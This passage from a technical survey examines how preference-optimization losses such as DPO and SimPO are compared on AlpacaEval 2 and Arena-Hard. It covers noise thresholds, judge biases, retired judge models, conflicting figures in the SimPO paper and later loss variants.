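For Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) wanted prompts that would tell strong models apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, they started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are requests to solve a well-defined technical problem.

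The opponent model is GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and the judge is again gpt-4-1106-preview. The judge writes its own solution to the problem before giving a verdict. It then chooses one of five grades, from a strong preference for one answer through a tie to a strong preference for the other. Because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position, the software runs each comparison twice, with the order swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A heavy loss lowers the model's score more than a narrow one.

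Li and colleagues turn the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. When every comparison involves the same opponent, the score is the same as the weighted win rate. For example, if a model wins a weighted 20% of its comparisons, the best-fitting rating difference is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and $\sigma(-1.39)$ is 20% again. The formula only becomes useful when further terms are added, such as one for length.

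Arena-Hard compares models with GPT-4-0314, a much weaker opponent than the GPT-4 Turbo used in AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4-0314 itself has an LC win rate of only 35.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues still found that their models generally won less often on Arena-Hard, so its prompts must be considerably harder for a 7B model. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

### How large a gap has to be

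Meng and colleagues report a "standard deviation" of 0.7 to 1.4 points beside their AlpacaEval 2 scores. This appears to be the standard error that the software prints, which the documentation on PyPI defines as the error of the raw win rate over the different prompts. The size fits. For a raw win rate of 20.8%, 805 plain wins and losses would give

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.208 \times 0.792}{805}} = 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

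The table has 1.2, and a slightly lower value is to be expected because graded preferences vary less than wins and losses.

Suppose two models have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.56$. To pass a two-sided test at the 95% level, the gap must exceed 1.96 × 1.56, or about 3.1 points. LMSYS's definition of separability uses a stricter criterion, that the two 95% intervals do not overlap, which would require a gap of 4.3 points. These thresholds apply to raw win rates. Meng and colleagues give no separate error for the LC win rate, so 3.1 is only a rough guide there.

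The error estimates how much the score would move if the benchmark had drawn 805 other prompts of the same kind. It also includes randomness in individual answers and verdicts. It does not include variation from the training seed, because all 805 answers come from one set of trained weights. If a lucky seed produced a model that is slightly better on everything, adding more prompts would only confirm that this model is better, without showing whether the algorithm is.

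In the other direction, the independence assumption is too pessimistic. Both models answer the same prompts and face the same opponent's answers, so a prompt on which GPT-4 Turbo did badly is easier for both of them. Much of this shared luck cancels when one compares the models prompt by prompt. With standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two models' results across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

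$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}.$$

The table shows how much this lowers the threshold for errors of 1.0 and 1.2. The last column also assumes a seed effect with a standard deviation of one point for each method.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed, prompts only | Gap needed, prompts and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
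| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Pairing by prompt can thus almost halve the threshold if seeds do not matter, but it lowers the threshold much less if they do. The one-point seed effect is only an illustration, and measuring the real effect requires training each method several times with different seeds.

The paired calculation needs the verdict on every prompt, so a published table of averages is not enough. AlpacaEval's software saves these verdicts along with the score. For Arena-Hard, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows the verdicts for 72 models on all 500 prompts.

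Arena-Hard's software computes 95% intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the existing verdicts with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. In Meng and colleagues' results, the interval is about 1.5 points either side for a score near 17% and about 2.2 for one near 33%. Two independent scores near 33% would therefore also have to differ by about 3.1 points to be statistically distinguishable. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because resampling verdicts one at a time would treat them as independent, and the two verdicts on each prompt concern the same pair of answers.

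### Temperature and software settings

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 69%, 26% and 5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100%. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the fewest top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a given total.

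Arena-Hard uses greedy decoding by default, but whoever runs AlpacaEval 2 chooses the decoding settings. Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral Base, 0.5 for Mistral Instruct, and 0.9 for both Llama 3 settings. They took the two Mistral values from earlier models' configurations. For Llama 3 Base, they tried five temperatures with DPO and used the best one for every method.

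*RainbowPO* (2024), which combines the ingredients of several DPO variants, also uses a temperature of 0.7, but with a top-p of 0.1. In the example, the first token alone exceeds 10%, so the software discards the other two and always picks the first. The same happens whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 10%, so these settings are almost greedy. The two papers' AlpacaEval 2 scores therefore come from quite different ways of generating text, even though both list the same temperature.

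Using the same temperature for every model in a paper removes this difference. That temperature may still suit one method better than another, because some losses concentrate a model's probabilities on a few tokens more strongly than others do.

The score also depends on the software used. AlpacaEval's developers changed the default to version 2 and later made the LC win rate the headline figure, so the same command can return a different kind of score depending on the release. Other packages reimplement the benchmark, and one of them, EvalScope, computes only the raw win rate, according to its *alpaca eval* page. AlpacaEval's software also stores and reuses verdicts, so running it again on the same answers returns the same preferences and doesn't test how consistent the judge is.

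### Style, and GPT-4 as both teacher and judge

Formatting can also change a score. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different style instructions and ran it on Arena-Hard. They then rescored the answers with "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for an answer's length and its use of Markdown headings, bold text and lists. These terms work much like the length term in AlpacaEval 2.

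| Instruction to the model | Standard score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Instructing a model to give more detail raised its Arena-Hard score by 9 points, about three times the noise threshold, without any training. A loss that happens to make a model's answers more detailed can raise the score in the same way. Style control removes this advantage, but it also puts the version instructed to use more Markdown almost 7 points below the model without instructions. Either the heavy formatting made the answers worse or the control subtracts too much. Papers that report the original Arena-Hard score, including *SimPO*, do not apply this control.

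Length and formatting are visible, so one can correct for them, but the judge's other preferences are harder to correct for. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's models lower.

In the Base setting, GPT-4 still both rates the training pairs and judges the results, which is the overlap that worried Lambert. Every algorithm trains on the same ratings, but the resulting advantage cancels out in a comparison only if all the algorithms learn GPT-4's preferences equally well. A loss that fits the ratings more closely will also pick up more of GPT-4's quirks, which will raise its score. In the Instruct setting, the connection is less direct because a small ranking model labels the pairs.

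Li and colleagues suggest combining judges from different companies. Averaging GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.97. Averaging doesn't help with errors that both judges share.

### The retirement of the judges

The judge behind the standard scores, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available through OpenAI's regular API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut it down on March 26, 2026, together with GPT-4-0314. The page also listed a second shutdown date for the judge, October 23, but a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that it had already gone. A later version of GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, was also due to shut down on October 23. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns, so it has presumably gone too. OpenAI sometimes arranges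 dedicated access to a retired model for individual customers, but a public benchmark can't rely on that. In July 2026, the software EvalScope still named gpt-4-1106-preview as its default judge.

Losing the opponent models matters much less, because their answers are on file and anyone can reuse them. New answers, however, need new verdicts, and a different judge gives different ones. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent throughout:

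| Judge | Tested: Claude 3 Opus | Tested: Mistral Large | Tested: GPT-4 (June 2023) | Tested: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but their scores differ by up to 17 points, and the gaps between models also vary. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus is, and 2.0 when Mistral Large is. A new method that scores 5 points higher under a new judge than DPO did under GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 may therefore be better than DPO, equal to it or worse.

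A fair comparison now requires the same judge to evaluate both the old and the new answers. This is practical if the earlier team published its answers or trained weights. For the LC win rate, the frozen difficulty values $\gamma_x$ should also be re-estimated for the new judge, because they come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts.

Arena-Hard now has a second version. SourcePulse's summary page, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, lists 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Because the prompts and judges differ, v2.0 scores are not directly comparable with v0.1 scores. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so v2.0 would lose one of its judges then.

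Using an open model as the judge would avoid the problem, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights, but the open judges tested so far have their own drawbacks. In the AlpacaEval developers' comparison with human votes, Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority almost as often as a version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge (67.5% against 68.1%). But it preferred the longer answer 79% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4 Turbo. When Li and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the judge on Arena-Hard, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.93 to 0.71.

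## SimPO turns the recipe into a comparison protocol, May 2024

In May 2024, Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen combined the Zephyr recipe with the two newer benchmarks to test their own loss, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). They first compared it with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO, a version of DPO that discourages long responses. They later added CPO and two older losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF. Saeidi and colleagues had compared four losses on the same data a month earlier, but Meng and colleagues tested more losses, tuned each one, and published nearly everything another team would need to add another loss to the comparison.

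### From the DPO loss to the SimPO loss

DPO gives each response the reward $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which depends on both the trained model and the reference model, but only the trained model is used to generate responses. Meng and colleagues examined the UltraFeedback training pairs for which a DPO-trained model gave the better response the higher reward. In almost half of them, the better response still had a lower average log-probability per token than the worse one.

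To close this gap, they first dropped the reference model from the reward, which leaves $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. On its own this works badly, because a longer response usually has a lower log-probability however good it is. They therefore divided by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The last change is a target margin $\gamma$ (gamma), which they subtract from the difference between the two rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is the SimPO loss:

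$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big].$$

The pair from the DPO example shows how this works. Suppose the better response has 150 tokens and the worse one 100.

| | Better response | Worse response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −120 | −110 | −10 |
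| Per token | −0.80 | −1.10 | +0.30 |
| Log-probability after training | −115 | −125 | +10 |
| Per token | −0.77 | −1.25 | +0.48 |

Before training, the worse response has the higher total, but the better one is ahead per token. For Mistral-7B in the Base setting, Meng and colleagues used a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 1.6. The number inside $\sigma$ therefore starts at 2.0 × 0.30 − 1.6 = −1.0, for a loss of 1.31. After training it is −0.63 and the loss is 1.06. The pair's weight in the gradient is still 0.65, whereas under DPO at a beta of 0.1 it had fallen to 0.12, leaving the pair little further effect. In SimPO the weight stays large until the per-token difference passes $\gamma/\beta$ = 0.8, where the better response's tokens are on (geometric) average 2.2 times as probable as the worse one's.

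DPO has a margin too, although its formula hides it. One can rearrange the expression inside its $\sigma$ as

$$\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The second bracket acts as a margin that the reference model sets for each pair. In the example it is −10 because the reference model gave the wrong response a higher probability, so DPO sets a lower target for the trained model on this pair. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

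Length normalization also changes which pairs influence training most. In DPO, each token of a response contributes fully to the update, so long responses change the weights more than short ones. SimPO averages over the tokens, which removes this effect.

Because SimPO needs no reference model, training took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than with an ordinary DPO implementation. DPO could match the memory saving by computing the reference model's log-probabilities separately. But nothing in SimPO's loss penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

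### Four settings

The team ran the comparison on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting.

| Setting | Starting model | Responses in the pairs | Who ranked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Zephyr's SFT model | UltraFeedback's original responses | GPT-4 |
| Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned by the team on UltraChat-200k | UltraFeedback's original responses | GPT-4 |
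| Mistral-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | The starting model's own | PairRM |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The starting model's own | PairRM |

Mistral-Base is thus the second half of the Zephyr recipe, starting from the same weights. The Instruct settings take only the prompts from UltraFeedback, not the original responses or GPT-4's ratings. The starting model wrote five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and PairRM, a small ranking model, picked the best and the worst. In their conference slides, Meng and colleagues call the result "on-policy" UltraFeedback data, meaning that the model in training wrote it. Strictly, this is true only until the first update changes the model.

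The Base models were fine-tuned on public data, whereas the Instruct settings start from chat models whose training Mistral AI and Meta have not fully disclosed. In the Mistral-Base data, the preferred responses also tend to be longer than the rejected ones, while in the Mistral-Instruct data the two are about equally long. Because the starting model, the responses and the ranker all change between the two kinds of setting, any of them could explain a difference between the Base and Instruct results.

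Meng and colleagues encouraged others to "adopt these settings for better and fairer comparisons" of algorithms. Their code repository, which builds on Hugging Face's alignment-handbook, has a configuration file for each setting, written for eight H100 processors. On Hugging Face, they released 47 trained models, which cover almost every method in every setting, and two sets of about 61,800 Llama 3 pairs. A team with a new loss can train one model, score it, and compare the result with nine existing ones. It can also rescore the released models with the same judge and software it uses for its own model.

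The ORPO result for Mistral-Base does not follow the protocol. According to a footnote in the paper, ORPO started from the same SFT models as the other methods. But for this setting, Meng and colleagues list a model released by ORPO's designers at the Korean university KAIST, and the Hugging Face collection has no ORPO model for it. The KAIST team trained without a separate SFT stage, so the model's score reflects a different recipe as well as a different loss.

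### Results on Mistral-7B

The table shows the results for both Mistral settings. LC and raw are the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and AH is Arena-Hard, all in percent.

| Method | Base, LC | Base, raw | Base, AH | Instruct, LC | Instruct, raw | Instruct, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
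| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 27.3 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

SimPO has the highest LC win rate in both settings and in both Llama 3 settings. Whether these leads exceed the noise depends on which sources of noise are included. In the next table, the fourth column gives the lead over DPO that a 95% test would require if the choice of prompts were the only source. The last column adds the illustrative seed effect of one point per method. Both columns treat the two models' errors as independent and use the standard errors of the raw win rate in place of those for the LC win rate.

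| Setting | DPO → SimPO, LC | Lead | Needed, prompts only | Needed, prompts and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 → 21.5 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 → 22.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

All four leads pass the lower bar, but only the Mistral leads pass the higher one. Against the runner-up in each setting, usually R-DPO, the lead shrinks to between 3.6 and 4.8 points, and in Llama-3-Instruct it falls below even the lower bar. Still, the four results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If all nine trained methods were equally good and only chance separated them, a method named in advance would come first in all four settings once in 6,561 tries. Chance is a poor explanation for SimPO's lead, but better tuning or a judge biased toward SimPO's style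 could produce the same pattern.

Length accounts for part of the raw win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's in Mistral-Base and 21% longer in Mistral-Instruct, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that SimPO does not substantially lengthen responses. SimPO argues in an appendix that the method exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one, but in Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled rate is lower (32.1% against 34.8%). SimPO still leads DPO after the correction for length, though in Mistral-Instruct its lead falls from 9.9 points to 5.3.

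On Arena-Hard, SimPO is far ahead in Mistral-Base, but in Mistral-Instruct CPO beats it by 22.6 to 21.0. That lead is weak evidence that CPO is better, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and CPO's answers are about 50% longer. ORPO's lead over DPO is harder to dismiss. ORPO scores 20.8, about level with SimPO and 4.5 points above DPO, which is well beyond the noise, and its answers are only 2% longer than DPO's. Yet on AlpacaEval 2's LC win rate, ORPO is 2.3 points below DPO. A researcher using only Arena-Hard would have concluded that several variants improve on DPO in this setting, while one using only AlpacaEval 2 would have concluded that only SimPO does.

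The other variants do poorly on the LC win rate, a result that later work cites less often than SimPO's win. In 25 of the 28 comparisons with DPO (seven methods in four settings), the variant scores lower. R-DPO scores higher in the other three, by 0.5 to 2.3 points, all within the noise. IPO trails DPO by at least 3 points in every setting. Meng and colleagues say that many variants show no empirical advantage over standard DPO, although most of the papers that introduced those variants had reported one. The SimPO paper is therefore also evidence that a variant's win over DPO in its own paper often fails to carry over to other researchers' experiments.

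### Conflicting figures

The paper reports the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores twice, in the main results table and in an appendix with lengths and error estimates. The scores differ between the two places for three methods in Llama-3-Base.

| Method | LC, main | LC, appendix | Raw, main | Raw, appendix | AH, main | AH, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 12.1 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
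| SLiC-HF | 12.3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The main table and the appendix contain the same six AlpacaEval 2 scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but match them to different methods. In the main table, RRHF has the scores that the appendix lists for SLiC-HF, SLiC-HF has those listed for CPO, and CPO has those listed for RRHF.

The Arena-Hard column of the main table shows how this probably happened. Its three values, 6.3, 6.0 and 5.8, also appear in the next column as the MT-Bench scores of SLiC-HF, CPO and RRHF, in that order. Someone apparently pasted these MT-Bench scores into the Arena-Hard column, one method out of place.

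The appendix is therefore more likely to be right, and the answer lengths support this. CPO's answers were by far the longest in this setting, and in both Instruct settings its raw win rate is higher than its LC win rate, as expected for a model with long answers. The same is true for Llama-3-Base in the appendix (13.7% raw against 12.3% LC), but not in the main table. The appendix figures are unchanged in the last version of the paper, which includes experiments from September 2024.

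The Mistral-Base results have smaller discrepancies. The Arena-Hard scores for RRHF and CPO are 5.8 and 6.9 in the main table but swapped in the appendix. R-DPO scores 8.0 in the main table but 9.9 in the appendix and in Meng and colleagues' model list. The Mistral table above uses the appendix figures for Arena-Hard.

This matters for CPO, whose Arena-Hard score for Llama-3-Base in the main table is about half what it should be, and for any later paper that copies that table instead of rescoring the released models. It does not affect SimPO or DPO.

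### What each part of the loss contributes

To find out which of SimPO's changes matters, Meng and colleagues trained it once without length normalization and once with gamma at zero. In July 2024, after other researchers had asked whether the same ideas would help DPO, they also ran the experiment in the other direction. They added length normalization to DPO,

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\Delta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\Delta(y_l)\Big),$$

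and, in a separate run, a constant margin.

| Loss | Base, LC | Base, AH | Instruct, LC | Instruct, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with gamma at zero | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

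SimPO depends heavily on length normalization. Without it, the LC win rate drops by 9.6 points in Mistral-Base and 13.0 in Mistral-Instruct, to well below DPO in both, and the model tends to write long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability rises to 0.82, compared with 0.34 for normal SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. DPO falls in between because it divides by the reference model's probability, which is also low for long responses, and this cancels some of the effect of length.

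Setting the margin, gamma, to zero lowers SimPO's score by 4.7 points in Mistral-Base but only 1.2 in Mistral-Instruct, a drop within the noise. The smaller drop is unsurprising because the tuned gamma for Mistral-Instruct was only 0.3. In Mistral-Base, SimPO without the margin is just 1.7 points ahead of DPO and slightly behind R-DPO, so its advantage there depends on a constant that DPO does not have.

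The most informative result in the table is for the modified DPO on Mistral-Base. With length normalization alone, DPO reaches an LC win rate of 21.0%, which is 5.9 points above ordinary DPO and half a point below SimPO. Its difference from SimPO is within the noise both here and on Arena-Hard, where it is 1.4 points. SimPO keeps a visible lead only on the raw win rate, 20.8% to 17.7%. So in the setting where SimPO had its largest LC lead, DPO can nearly catch up while keeping its reference model and without an added margin. This suggests that SimPO's gain here came more from length normalization than from matching the reward to the probabilities the model uses when it writes, which was Meng and colleagues' original motivation.

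In Mistral-Instruct, length normalization *lowers* DPO's LC win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, more than noise would explain. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, since normalization helps when the better responses are mostly longer, as in Mistral-Base, and has nothing to correct when the better and worse responses are about equally long. That explains why the win rate didn't rise, but not why it fell 5 points. Part of the drop may come from the choice of beta, because length normalization changes its scale and a value that suits ordinary DPO would be far too small for the modified loss. Adding a margin to DPO did not help in either setting, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the margin the reference model already provides.

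These results don't explain why SimPO beats DPO in Mistral-Instruct, where neither change helps DPO and gamma hardly matters. Meng and colleagues also showed that, on held-out pairs, SimPO gives the better response the higher reward more often than DPO does. Their experiments with gamma cast doubt on this as an explanation, because raising gamma kept increasing ranking accuracy while the AlpacaEval 2 score first rose and then fell. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why SimPO works.

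### Better-ranked pairs for Llama 3

Also in July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of PairRM. They call the new models version 0.2.

| Method | LC, PairRM | LC, ArmoRM | Raw, PairRM | Raw, ArmoRM | AH, PairRM | AH, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | 28.4 | 31.6 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 26.2 | 29.3 |
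| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 47.5 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

Every score rose with the new pairs. DPO gained 7.9 points on the LC win rate, nearly twice SimPO's lead over DPO on the old pairs, so DPO on the new pairs beats SimPO on the old ones. Changing the ranker raised the score more than changing the loss. SimPO gained 9.0 points, but its beta also went from 2.5 to 10 and its gamma from 1.4 to 3, so the gain is not purely an effect of the data. In their README, Meng and colleagues credit researchers at Meta with the idea of a larger beta.

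DPO and SimPO now tie at 47.5% on the raw win rate, and their Arena-Hard scores differ by 1.3 points. SimPO's LC win rate is still 5.5 points higher, because its answers are 11% shorter. If GPT-4 Turbo rates two models equally despite a bias toward long answers, the one with shorter answers probably has the better content. But this advantage appears only after a statistical correction for length, which the other two scores lack.

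Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between algorithms become less pronounced with a strong starting model and better data. The table supports this for the leading group on Arena-Hard, where DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO were within 3.3 points of each other before and are within 1.5 now. But across all nine methods, the gap between best and worst grew on every measure, for example from 17.8 to 19.8 points on the LC win rate, and SimPO's LC lead over DPO also grew. Better data helped the leading methods at least as much as most of the others, and KTO hardly gained.

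The methods with the best chat scores also made the model worse at mathematics. Before preference optimization, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With the PairRM data, DPO lowered this to 49.8%, SimPO to 50.7% and R-DPO to 43.9%. CPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO, which all include an SFT term that keeps the better response likely, stayed above 64%. Meng and colleagues then added such a term to SimPO on the new data. Its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but its LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, below DPO's. A lower learning rate also preserves mathematical ability but somewhat reduces chat scores. The protocol ranks methods by chat scores alone, so a loss that changes the model cautiously will rank below one that weakens its other abilities.

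In September 2024 the team applied DPO and SimPO to Google's newer chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it, with ArmoRM as the ranker. This time neither loss hurt math performance. SimPO reached an LC win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 67.8% for DPO, but the two were nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. The table lists three SimPO runs with different learning rates and only one DPO run. For both of the strongest starting models, SimPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 disappears on Arena-Hard.

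Human votes on Chatbot Arena provided an independent check. Training with SimPO moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th place to 25th, making it first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and, according to Meng and colleagues, on a par with Google's 27-billion-parameter version. The training used 50,000 examples and took 16 processor-hours. The higher ranking is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the model in ways that people notice. However, Meng and colleagues submitted only their best model, so the votes cannot show whether DPO on the same data would have done as well.

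## How papers from 2024 to 2026 reused the setting

Meng and colleagues had invited others to adopt their four settings, and several teams did. Most of the losses these teams tested were meant to reduce the tuning that DPO and SimPO require. The resulting tables are less comparable than they look, even though they cover the same models, data and benchmarks. Many of the DPO and SimPO scores agree only because one paper copied them from another. Where a later paper reports different scores for these two methods, the difference can be larger than the improvement it claims.

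### What the new losses change

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, let beta vary during training, because they had found that the best value depends on the pairs. They ran DPO on Pythia, a family of small open models, with dialogue pairs from Anthropic. When the two responses were close in quality, the win rate fell from 42% to 33% as beta rose from 0.1 to 0.5. When they replaced the worse response with the output of a small SFT model, which made the two responses very different, a larger beta helped instead. β-DPO therefore sets beta anew for each batch:

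$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big].$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the default beta, $\bar M$ is the average difference between the DPO rewards of the better and worse responses in the batch, and $M_0$ is a running average of that difference. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much beta changes when $\bar M$ differs from $M_0$. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch with $\bar M$ 0.4 above $M_0$ gets a beta of 0.12.

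Two later methods make such adjustments for each pair. AlphaDPO, from largely the same group, reintroduces a reference model to vary SimPO's margin. ε-DPO varies the strength of DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed the constants altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big) + \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

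Each exponential is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to a response's tokens. In the example pair from the SimPO section, the averages before training are 45% for the better response and 33% for the worse one, so the loss is −0.12. After training, they are 46% and 29%, and the loss is −0.18. The formula has no beta, margin or reference model, but users must still choose a learning rate.

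RMiPO, a method from April 2026, keeps SimPO's loss and computes a separate margin for each pair. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, base the margin on how much the prompt raises the probability of a response:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y), \qquad \gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\, e^{-\max(0,\; \mathrm{PMI}(y_w) - \mathrm{PMI}(y_l))}.$$

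A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so its pointwise mutual information with the prompt is low. If the better response depends much more on the prompt than the worse one does, the pair gets a small margin and soon stops influencing training, while other pairs keep a larger margin. RMiPO still has a beta and two limits for the margin, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the need for manual tuning but does not reduce the number of constants.

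Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replaced SimPO's beta and gamma with one target, $\xi$ (xi), for a ratio. With $a$ for a response's log-probability per token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\Big(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\Big)^2\Big].$$

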